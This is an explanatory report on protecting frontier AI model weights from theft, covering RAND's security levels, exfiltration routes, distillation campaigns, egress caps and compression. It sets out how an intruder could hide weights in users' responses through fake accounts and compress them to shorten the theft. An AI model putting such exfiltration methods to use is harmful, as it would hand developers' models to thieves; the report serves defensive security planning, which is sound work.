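# Detecting and blocking the theft of frontier AI model weights over the network

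## Model weights, who might steal them, and the ways out of a data centre

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A large language model such as Claude or GPT has many billions of them. When someone sends the model a question, a computer converts the words to numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications, and converts the result back into words. The weights contain everything the model learned from its training data. The rest of the software is comparatively small and standard, so anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

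Some developers publish their models' weights, so users can run the models on their own machines. The developer then cannot monitor their use or enforce safeguards, as CBS News explained in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access over the internet. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system that its owner controls. Anyone who received a closed model's exfiltrated weights could use the model as if its weights had been published.

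In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) argued that the weights deserve special protection because they are the end product of computing power, data and research together. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and produces (a thousand tokens is about 750 English words). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, but RAND thought this a weak barrier because many employees have to know the plan and the structure of the weights may reveal it.

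AI laboratories also have know-how worth stealing, such as training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of theft with the theft of weights. A thief can use stolen weights at once, by running the model or training it further, without doing any research. A stolen training method helps only a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, although it can then improve every later model that thief builds. Methods exist in code, documents and people's heads, and they can leak in a conversation. Guarding weights at the edge of a network is worth attempting mainly because nobody can memorise them or read them out over the telephone.

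In 2024, RAND put the size of frontier models' weight files in the terabytes and expected it to grow substantially. Developers of closed models rarely publish the size, so outsiders have to estimate it from the number of weights and the space each one takes. For example, a model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. Storing each weight less precisely makes the file smaller.

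Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft for a long time, and cannot get the copy back. A developer can close the account of a customer who misuses a model through its own service, or tighten a filter, but it has no such control over a stolen copy, which the thief can duplicate without limit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, stolen closed weights would carry risks similar to those of published ones, potentially without any of the mitigations. Closed models are also more capable on average than those with published weights, and a thief would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give developers a reason to be careful.

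### Where the copies are

A frontier model exists in many copies. RAND considered five environments in which a developer has to protect them: training, research, internal use by the company's own staff, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. During training, the weights are spread across a cluster of thousands of chips, and the software regularly saves a snapshot, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not waste the whole run. A late checkpoint is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. Researchers then load copies to test and adjust them. For the public service, the company loads the weights onto inference servers, which compute responses to users' requests. Many of these servers are in a cloud provider's data centres, so the developer also has to trust that provider's staff and equipment.

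One attack route in RAND's study is through extra copies of the weights that have weaker protection. A company could guard its main store well and still lose the weights from a forgotten test machine. RAND therefore recommended, as part of a fairly modest level of security, that developers gather all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems.

These copies need different amounts of contact with the outside world. A checkpoint in storage needs almost none, and at its strictest security level RAND would keep every copy outside production on a completely isolated network. Production copies are harder to protect because they have to process customer requests.

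### One request, from the user to the server and back

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request travels over the internet to a server called the gateway, which checks the user's account and forwards the request to an inference server with spare capacity. The inference server splits the text into tokens, runs them through the weights and picks the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the response is complete. It then sends the response to the gateway, which sends it to the user.

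The weights stay on the server while it handles a request, but the response has to leave. The response therefore counts as egress, the general term for data leaving a network or facility. An operator can block an inference server from contacting anything except its gateway and a few internal systems, but blocking responses would shut down the service.

An ordinary response of a thousand tokens is about 750 words, or 4.5 kilobytes of plain text, so two terabytes of weights are as large as more than 400 million such responses. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) acknowledges that this size makes weights harder to steal than, say, customer records. It also assumes that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole.

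A popular service sends a great many responses, though. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) treats this as the attacker's main advantage, because users expect to make an extremely large number of calls to the model every day. The paper says the defender benefits from the size of the weights and the predictability of the work, since an inference server does little besides multiply matrices and handle text. Services that return images, audio or video send more bytes per request, which leaves more room to hide stolen data.

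### The attackers and RAND's five levels

Potential thieves of model weights range from hobbyists to intelligence agencies. RAND ranked them by the resources behind a single operation, using five "operational capacity" categories from OC1 to OC5. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing a system that can withstand attackers in the matching category. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same attacker categories when they extended the framework in 2026.

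| Attacker category | People, time and maximum budget | Starting position | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access | SL2 |
| OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; an insider has far less | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access | SL3 |
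| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

RAND worded the aims of these levels cautiously. It says a system at SL1 can "likely thwart" amateurs, and it uses the same phrase up to SL4. It makes a weaker claim for SL5, that one could plausibly say such a system stops most top-priority state operations.

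SL1 is competent modern IT, with multifactor login and a cloud provider's guarded buildings. At SL2, a company applies industry best practice everywhere, encrypts the weights whenever they move, and keeps them off employees' own devices. SL3 adds software interfaces that let authorised staff use the weights but not easily copy them. For SL4, RAND assumes that ordinary software and general-purpose hardware may already be compromised, so it moves the critical restrictions, including a cap on how fast data can leave, into dedicated hardware. The required number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

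Insiders are hard to place on a scale of attackers' resources. A disgruntled researcher may have no budget and little hacking skill but may already hold credentials that a criminal group would spend months trying to obtain. RAND put insiders and criminal groups in one category because defending against either takes a similar investment, though it conceded that the measures overlap only partly. Some measures work against both because an outsider who takes over an employee's account then looks much like an insider. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

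It is less clear what each kind of attacker would do with the weights. In a forum post on possible motives, Dave Banerjee doubted that anyone would steal a model to sell access to it. Banerjee argued that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. This argument is weaker for a model that its developer has never put on sale, because the thief would have no direct competitor. It also applies only to open commercial sale, and a government that wanted the model for its own hackers or weapons researchers would not need to make a profit.

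To decide what each level should contain, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four cover familiar computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking access controls, and bypassing them. The others are attacks specific to AI systems, unusual access to data or networks, physical access, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence such as bribery and extortion. The experts scored each vector's feasibility for each attacker from one to five, and RAND generally placed a countermeasure at the lowest level where the matching attacker scored above one.

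According to RAND's press release for the study (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state might have more than an 80 percent chance. Eight of the 38 attack vectors looked infeasible for everyone up to criminal syndicates but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

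These scores are rounded expert judgements, and the experts disagreed most about the most capable attackers. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought SL3 measures would suffice against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that developers could use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running models, if they accepted limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The levels are therefore best read as a shared vocabulary for how much protection a company is aiming for, rather than as a measure of the probability that a theft will fail.

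### Four ways out

Many of RAND's 38 vectors concern how an attacker gets in. The attacker must then move a very large file out, and there are fewer ways to do that. These fall into four groups: ordinary network connections, data hidden in responses to users, physical removal, and side channels.

The simplest way to steal weights is to send the file over a network connection from a storage system, an inference server or an employee's laptop. Network defences are strongest against this method. Even when the data is encrypted, a router can record its source, destination, size and time of transfer. An operator can block connections to unapproved destinations, limit the volume of data sent and raise an alarm when a machine behaves unusually. These defences work only if the traffic passes through equipment that the operator controls and the attacker has not taken over. An employee who copies weights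 to a laptop and uploads them from home avoids the data centre's outer defences, though the transfer to the laptop may have left a record.

An attacker can hide the weights in responses to users, the one flow that the operator has to permit. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* examines an attacker who already controls an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights. The attacker opens fake customer accounts and collects the data piece by piece from the responses those accounts receive. Hiding data inside ordinary-looking messages is called steganography. At the router, this looks like normal traffic from an approved server through an approved gateway to a customer. Network equipment can still count the bytes, which is why egress limits matter, but finding the hidden data requires examining the responses themselves.

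A person can carry a storage drive or a whole server out of a data centre without a firewall detecting it. If the thief first had to copy the weights onto the drive, the internal network or storage system may have a record of that step. Otherwise, the defences are guards, searches, locked racks and encryption of the drive's contents. RAND's list of physical attacks extends to armed break-in and military takeover.

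The remaining possibility is a side channel, which carries information through a by-product of computing, such as the time a machine takes to respond or the electromagnetic signals it emits. Network equipment can measure when messages leave, which reveals some of the timing, but small delays may not look suspicious. It cannot detect electromagnetic emissions. Side-channel attacks were among the vectors RAND's experts disagreed about most, and it is hard to say how much of a terabyte-sized file anyone could realistically move this way.

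Most technical work focuses on one of these routes and assumes that other measures will close the rest. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, for instance, addresses data hidden in responses and explicitly excludes timing channels, uploads through a developer's laptop and theft of the device. This is reasonable for research, but a company that adopts the defence still has to close the other three routes. RAND similarly argued that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

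### Distillation takes no weights

In 2026 most public discussion of "stealing" AI models concerned distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a less capable model on the outputs of a larger one, according to the US government release carried in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. The copyist asks the larger model many questions and trains a separate model to answer in the same way. The larger model's weights never leave its developer's servers. The copyist gets a new set of weights, which may reproduce the original's abilities closely in some areas and poorly in others.

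Anthropic, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, called distillation a widely used and legitimate method, with which laboratories routinely make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of together creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of its terms of service. In April Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, warned that such campaigns let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A distilled model can score well on a test without matching the original on other tasks.

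The fullest official statement was a joint advisory that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued on 8 September 2026 about "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by companies based in China. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reported that, according to the agencies, these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", in a passage quoted by CyberScoop.

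Defences against weight theft do little to stop distillation. A billion tokens of English come to roughly 4.5 gigabytes of text, so a distillation campaign can succeed by transferring a small fraction of the data in a set of weights. An egress limit loose enough for normal business would let it through. A check that the responses were authentic would find nothing wrong, because the model did produce them for that account. Developers have to look for suspicious accounts and patterns of questions. RAND included distillation among its 38 vectors because it defined its subject to cover mimicking a model as well as stealing it, but the shared label can make the two problems look more similar than they are.

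### Known cases

No one has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025. A year later the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the same story, noted that the Financial Times gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models.

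RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta had given the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers when a copy appeared online in early 2023. Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that one of its models had leaked through a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so neither is much evidence of how well a data centre's defences would hold. They do illustrate how little a developer can do once a copy is circulating.

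ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that in early 2023 a hacker entered an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. The hacker took details from those discussions but is not believed to have reached algorithms or training data. OpenAI lost know-how, as companies do in trade-secret cases over code, chip designs or internal documents. Such losses can do serious commercial damage without giving anyone a working model. The owners of the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported used Claude without permission, but Anthropic was able to stop them by closing the accounts.

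The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. OpenAI told its employees and board about the forum intrusion but not the public, reasoning that no customer or partner data had been stolen and that the hacker seemed to have no government ties. The most serious thefts would also be the hardest to discover. RAND reports that skilled state intruders typically stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

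## Limiting how much data can leave each day

An inference server has to send responses, but its operator can limit how many bytes it sends. Suppose a model's weights take up ten terabytes and the data centre's outgoing connection carries at most one terabyte a day. A thief then needs at least ten days to send the weights out, even with full control of every machine inside. Security engineers call such a cap an egress limit or an upload limit. The equipment that enforces it only has to count bytes, not recognise which ones are stolen. The method suits only very large files such as weights, because smaller ones such as source code or emails would fit within any limit that allows normal business.

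### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt developed the idea for language models in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. In the most ambitious version of the proposal, a data centre sends out less data in total over a model's working life than the size of the model's weights. A thief who controlled every inference server then still could not send out all the weights over the network.

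Whether a company could do business under such a limit depends on how many tokens the model generates per weight. Greenblatt did not have the companies' figures, so he argued from the economics of training. Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of computing power, calls for training on about 20 tokens per weight. Greenblatt guessed that a company's best model would process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, because a company with more demand than that would do better to spend more on training a better model.

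Those numbers allow up to 2,000 tokens per weight, but many of those tokens would be in prompts, which do not have to leave the building. Greenblatt concluded that total output would probably be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the model, and might be smaller. The argument is weaker for cheap models, which companies keep small and use heavily.

A company could also reduce what it has to send. Greenblatt would put the weights in an inner data centre with a strict limit on outgoing data and let an outer data centre handle users. The outer site already has the prompt, so the inner site returns only the response. If the model writes several drafts and picks the best, the others stay inside. Most of the reasoning the model writes before it answers stays inside too. Researchers who run very large experiments could work in an adjoining facility with its own limit. Greenblatt also hoped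 to compress the responses heavily.

The most ambitious version depends on that compression. Greenblatt imagined a GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights that wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. At 0.1 bits per token, which Greenblatt considered optimistic, the books would total 10 terabytes, a tenth the size of the weights. At two bytes per token, roughly the space it takes to send each token as a number, they would total 1,600 terabytes.

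Greenblatt estimated a roughly 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply prevent anyone from taking the weights unless they also defeated the building's physical security. Greenblatt gave about 60% to a weaker claim, that serious work on compression and upload limits would yield a useful line of defence without strong guarantees. Greenblatt disclaimed expertise in security and published both estimates without review by specialists.

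One reader objected that the number of simultaneous users matters. If each session leaks 128 bytes of a 0.64-terabyte model, 10 million sessions a month would take more than 40 years to leak all of it, but a billion sessions a month would take about five months. Greenblatt agreed that the method requires total traffic to be comparable in size to the weights. Another reader asked about employees who download test results or server logs in bulk. Greenblatt accepted that staff might account for a large part of all output, but thought the total would still be manageable if the company took care with big log files. The proposal also doesn't stop intruders who control the servers from using the model there, unmonitored, without moving the weights.

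Greenblatt later found the idea somewhat less compelling because developers, OpenAI in particular, had turned to smaller models, which take less time to send over the same connection. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion weights and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, well below the original GPT-4. The growth of hidden reasoning helped defenders, because it uses a lot of computing power but is rarely sent to users.

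### How many days a theft takes

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* gives a formula for the number of days, T, that a thief needs to collect a model through responses to fake accounts:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model, E is the data that the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each response that can carry hidden data. The variable c has to be the fraction of the file that remains after compression, because it is in the numerator, although the paper describes it as the reduction in size. If compression shrinks the weights to a sixteenth of their size, c is 1/16, not 16.

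The paper's example is a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes. It assumes that there are 100 million daily users and that the thief controls 200,000 of them, because a larger share would be easy to notice. It sets s to 0.1 because published methods can hide up to five bits in an English word that takes up about 40 bits. The average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes. The thief then collects 600 megabytes a day and needs 6,000 days to copy the uncompressed file.

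The next table applies the formula to the paper's four user profiles. The last column uses the paper's assumed compression of 1/32, which it calls extreme.

| What the average user receives each day | Data per user | Time, uncompressed | Time at c = 1/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 1.5 megabytes | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 30 megabytes | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
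| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

In the text-only case, the service sends its 100 million users 3 terabytes a day, nearly the size of the model. The thief gets only 0.02% of that traffic. The small number of fake accounts and the small share of each response that carries hidden data slow the theft far more than any plausible cap would. A cap becomes important if the thief can get much more data out than the paper assumes, for example by altering responses to real customers and intercepting them on the way out.

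The paper also assumes, for simplicity, that every user receives the same amount, but real customers differ enormously. Spider's Web's *Google pokazał swoją potęgę. "Nigdy nie sądziłem, że powiem biliard* (2026), a Polish report on Google's developer conference in May, said that more than 375 of Google's customers had each processed over a trillion tokens in twelve months. If a tenth of those tokens were output, one such customer received about 1.2 gigabytes of text a day, as much as 40,000 of the paper's average users combined. The number of accounts is therefore a poor guide to how much data a thief could receive.

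The longer a theft takes, the more chances the developer has to notice it. If the chance of detection is p each day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed in T days is (1 − p)^T. At 1% a day, a theft that takes 160 days succeeds about 20% of the time. Compressing the file to a sixteenth of its size shortens the theft to 10 days and raises the chance of success to about 90%. The paper assumes a p of 0.1%, at which even the 160-day theft would succeed about 85% of the time.

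Nobody has measured p, and the formula treats it as a constant. The paper acknowledges that a thief who sends more data each day should be easier to catch, and that its model leaves this out. The model also assumes that each day brings a new, independent chance of detection. But if the developer's tools cannot detect a particular method at all, the thief is as safe on day 160 as on day one, and slowing the theft down helps only if someone improves the tools in the meantime.

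### The base case of one day

If a cap limits how much data can leave each day, stealing the weights takes at least as many days as the file size divided by the cap. Calculating this minimum requires no guesses about fake accounts or the share of traffic that hides stolen data. The cap cannot be lower than the amount of data customers need each day.

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A thief who used an entire daily allowance of that size would therefore need about one day to steal the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* starts from the same scenario.

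The traffic estimate is rough. Rinberg and colleagues started with OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. They allowed two bytes per token, assumed that half the tokens were output and guessed that OpenAI produced four times as much as OpenRouter. These figures actually give four terabytes a day, because a trillion tokens at two bytes each take up two terabytes, not the 500 gigabytes in their calculation. At four terabytes a day, the theft would take six hours. But they acknowledged that half is probably too high a share for output. A commenter on the post suggested 10%, based on OpenRouter's figures, which lowers the total to 0.8 terabytes. One terabyte is still a reasonable round number for that date, partly because the arithmetic error and the high output share roughly cancel out.

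A daily cap gives less protection to small files. A LoRA, a small add-on that adapts a model to a particular task, is typically 10 to 200 megabytes. A company might run a public model on its own premises with a private LoRA that it wants to protect. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimated from the habits of about 20 colleagues that such a team would send out roughly 0.7 gigabytes a day. A cap at that level would delay the theft of the LoRA by 20 minutes to 7 hours, depending on its size.

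### Traffic and model sizes in late 2026

Both numbers in the base case have grown. In May 2026 Google was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, or about 107 trillion a day, up from 480 trillion a month a year earlier, according to Spider's Web. Its model APIs, which let other companies' software use its models, handled 19 billion tokens a minute in May. By October they were handling 32 billion a minute, or 46 trillion a day, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*.

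A thief wants one particular model, so a single model's traffic is more useful than a company's total. Customers put 100 trillion tokens through Google's Gemini 4 Neon by API between its release on 18 November and 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). That averages about 6 trillion a day, excluding any use in Google's own products.

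All these figures combine the tokens that models read with those they write, and only the written ones have to leave. The 10% share for output is a guess based on one service's customers, and it may be falling. Exame's *O paradoxo dos tokens* (2026) describes a report in which the consultancy Exponential View found that total token volume grew 39-fold between January 2025 and April 2026, while output grew 30-fold. If so, output's share shrank by about a quarter in those 15 months, and growth in total tokens overstates the growth in what a cap has to let through.

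Model sizes are harder to establish. In April 2026 Bojie Li of Pine AI published a method that estimates a closed model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall, calibrated on 89 models with published weights. The analyst Alan D. Thompson lists the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as about 9.7 trillion weights, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. Critics accept that larger models recall more facts but think the method overstates how closely size and recall are related. At one byte per weight, the central estimate gives a file of 9.7 terabytes, nearly ten times the base case. The trend towards smaller models that had worried Greenblatt seems to have reversed.

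No public source gives both the size and the traffic of one current model. The table therefore combines the GPT-5.5 size estimate with Google's traffic, assuming that a tenth of tokens are output and that each takes two bytes.

| Case | Weights | Text sent per day | Time if the thief uses all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original base case | 1 terabyte | 1 terabyte | 1 day |
| Traffic of Gemini 4 Neon's API | 9.7 terabytes | 1.25 terabytes | 8 days |
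| Traffic of all Google's model APIs, October | 9.7 terabytes | 9.2 terabytes | 1 day |
| All tokens Google processed, May | 9.7 terabytes | 21 terabytes | 11 hours |

The estimated time to steal the weights ranges from half a day to about a week, depending mainly on how much of a company's traffic passes through the same limit. Uncertainty about model size has just as large an effect. In the Gemini 4 Neon case, Li's size interval alone gives a range from under 3 days to 23 days. Sending the responses as plain text, at about 4.5 bytes per token, would more than halve every time in the table except the base case.

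The commenter who suggested the 10% share also estimated that a single data centre produces one to ten terabytes of output a day and holds one to ten terabytes of weights. Rinberg largely agreed. At those rates, a data centre's total output would match the size of the weights in anywhere from 2.4 hours to ten days. The upper output estimate was based on Google's volume continuing to double every two months, as it had in mid-2025, which would have meant a 16-fold rise in eight months. Google's volume instead rose from about one quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025 to 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, so output per data centre may be nearer the lower estimate.

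At its early pace, Gemini 4 Neon's API would write about 114 trillion tokens in six months. For a model of 9.7 trillion weights, that is 12 tokens per weight, well within the "few orders of magnitude" that Greenblatt originally assumed. But in bytes, the text would be more than 20 times the size of the weights file. Developers therefore can't set a lifetime cap below the size of the weights unless they can compress responses by more than that ratio. A cap that delays thieves for several days looks realistic for a single large model.

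### Thefts that take hours, weeks or years

The value of a delay of several days depends on what the developer does with it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* divides thefts into three regimes by speed. A fast theft finishes before people can react. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives an incident-response team time to find it and step in. A slow one takes months or years, and by the end the stolen model may no longer be worth having.

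A daily cap makes the most difference to fast thefts. Without one, a connection of 100 gigabits per second could carry a ten-terabyte file in about 13 minutes. Even an immediate alarm would be too late, because the thief does not mind being caught after the file has gone. With a cap of one terabyte a day, the same theft would take ten days.

The cap only delays the thief, who will finish on the tenth day unless someone notices the theft, finds the compromised machines and disconnects them. In the discussion under *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg described the cap as a way to move thefts from the fast regime to the intermediate one. Monitoring and incident response then have to move them into the slow regime by forcing a thief who wants to stay hidden to send much less data.

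In the slow regime, the thief already sends far less data than the cap allows, so lowering the cap has little effect. The risk depends more on how much data the thief can send undetected and how quickly the model loses its value. Rinberg suggested that newer models would be meaningfully different after two years, but a government that wanted the model for a particular purpose might be content with an old one. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) notes that a leak too slow to carry the weights can still carry passwords or other small secrets.

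### Spare capacity and visible disruption

The one-day base case assumes that the thief uses the whole allowance, which would leave no room for real responses. A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* questioned whether every request to OpenAI could fail for 24 hours without anyone noticing. Rinberg agreed that someone would probably notice and treated the one-day figure as a worst case that users of the estimate could scale. A thief who used only 10% of the traffic would need ten times as long.

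This reply makes the cap look better than the base case suggests, but it applies only to a cap barely above customer demand. Demand for a chatbot varies during the day, so a company that sets its limit at the average will cut off customers at busy times. Suppose customers need one terabyte a day on average and the company allows three. A thief can then send out two terabytes a day without displacing any responses, and steal a ten-terabyte model in five days. The operator could still notice that outgoing traffic had tripled, if it were watching for that.

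Rinberg suggested a standard technique called token bucket rate limiting, in which the "tokens" are permits to send data, not units of text. The permits accumulate at a steady rate up to a fixed maximum, and the system uses them up as it sends data. It can send more in a busy hour by using permits saved during a quiet one, but the total over a longer period stays capped. If the company in the example allowed short bursts within a daily total of 1.2 terabytes, the thief could take only 0.2 terabytes a day without crowding out customers. At that rate, the theft would take 50 days.

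A daily limit works only if the company forecasts demand well. A popular new model can attract far more use than expected, and staff will be tempted to raise the limit quickly when paying customers start to see errors. An intruder could wait for that to happen. The rule is simple enough to check, though. Rinberg estimated that a software version should take fewer than 200 lines of code, and a cable with low enough bandwidth would also enforce the limit. Anthropic already uses egress limits as one of its defences.

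### Many servers and many sites

A frontier model runs on thousands of servers, and each sends only a small part of the total outbound data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a ten-terabyte model, that is one gigabyte per server, which could easily fall below a limit set for individual machines. The limit therefore has to apply to the connection that all the servers share.

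The same problem arises when a company has several sites. If it runs a ten-terabyte model at ten sites, each with a cap of one terabyte a day, a thief with access to one site needs ten days to copy the model, but a thief with access to all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish in one day. Compromising every site is harder than compromising one, but the sites often run the same software and have the same administrators. To claim ten days of protection against such a thief, the company has to cap the total leaving all its sites at one terabyte a day.

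A cap on outgoing traffic also affects legitimate transfers between data centres. An inference site can still receive a new model, but the site sending it needs a cap high enough to let the whole file out. At one terabyte a day, sending a ten-terabyte model would delay its release by ten days. The company could exempt approved transfers, but a thief who can imitate one would then avoid the cap. Greenblatt suggested training the model in a separate data centre with even stricter limits, then physically carrying the weights to the inference site. This removes the need to send the weights over the network, but someone has to guard a small, extremely valuable storage device in transit.

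The daily limit must also allow for backups, error logs and the commands that engineers send to remote machines. Greenblatt expected this traffic to be tiny if the company planned for it.

### Images, audio and video

The estimates so far cover only text. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI says people generate around 4 billion images a week with its products. At 1.5 megabytes per image, the size used in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, those images total about 860 terabytes a day. If a single limit covered all of them, a thief who used the entire allowance could take a 9.7-terabyte model in 16 minutes. Using only 1% of the allowance, the thief would still need little more than a day.

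Google's output is on a similar scale. Spider's Web reported that by May 2026 people had created more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana model, and that Google had added its hidden SynthID watermark to more than 60,000 years of audio. Media files may also have more room for hidden data than text does, because small changes to a pixel or a sound are harder to notice than an odd word choice.

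*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* proposes limiting transfers inside the data centre. Many services use a separate system to turn a language model's text into speech or pictures. The developer can physically separate the two, so that the language model's servers send only text to the media system, under a limit suited to text. The media system can then have a high-bandwidth connection to the outside while the language model's servers do not. This does not help if one model produces both text and images, because the servers that hold its weights then have to send the images too.

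## How compression helps the thief and the defender

The minimum time needed to steal the weights is their size divided by the daily cap, and compression can reduce both numbers. If the weights are one terabyte and the cap is one terabyte a day, the theft takes at least one day. A thief who compresses the weights to 100 gigabytes needs only a tenth of that time. If the developer compresses a day's responses from one terabyte to 100 gigabytes and lowers the cap to match, stealing the uncompressed weights takes at least ten days. If both the thief and the developer compress their data this much, the minimum is one day again.

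### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Developers already compress weights to make models cheaper to run. A model usually starts with 16 bits per weight. *BitShare* (Ren, Paria et al., 2026) describes the standard compressed formats as close to lossless at four bits, but worse at three and especially at two. These formats have to unpack quickly because the computer uses the weights for every token. A thief can accept slow unpacking, and can then train the model for a while to repair the damage from compression.

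*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* measured how much that freedom helps. The researchers compressed two open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and briefly retrained the compressed copies. They then gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%, and measured how well they predicted ordinary web text. The last column below shows the web-text results converted to perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

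| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller than at 16 bits | MMLU score | Perplexity, original = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | 1 | 56.5% | 1 |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% | 1.05 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% | 1.5 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% | 2.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | 1 | 70.5% | 1 |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% | 1.3 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% | 1.8 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5% | 2.0 |

In the paper's main result, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points on the exam after being compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. A model compressed to that size with AQLM, an existing method designed for running models, scored no better than guessing. A model that started from random weights and received the same retraining also scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed weights. The retraining used a billion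 tokens, about one seven-thousandth of the model's original training data. But perplexity rose by half, so the copy was more damaged than its exam score suggests.

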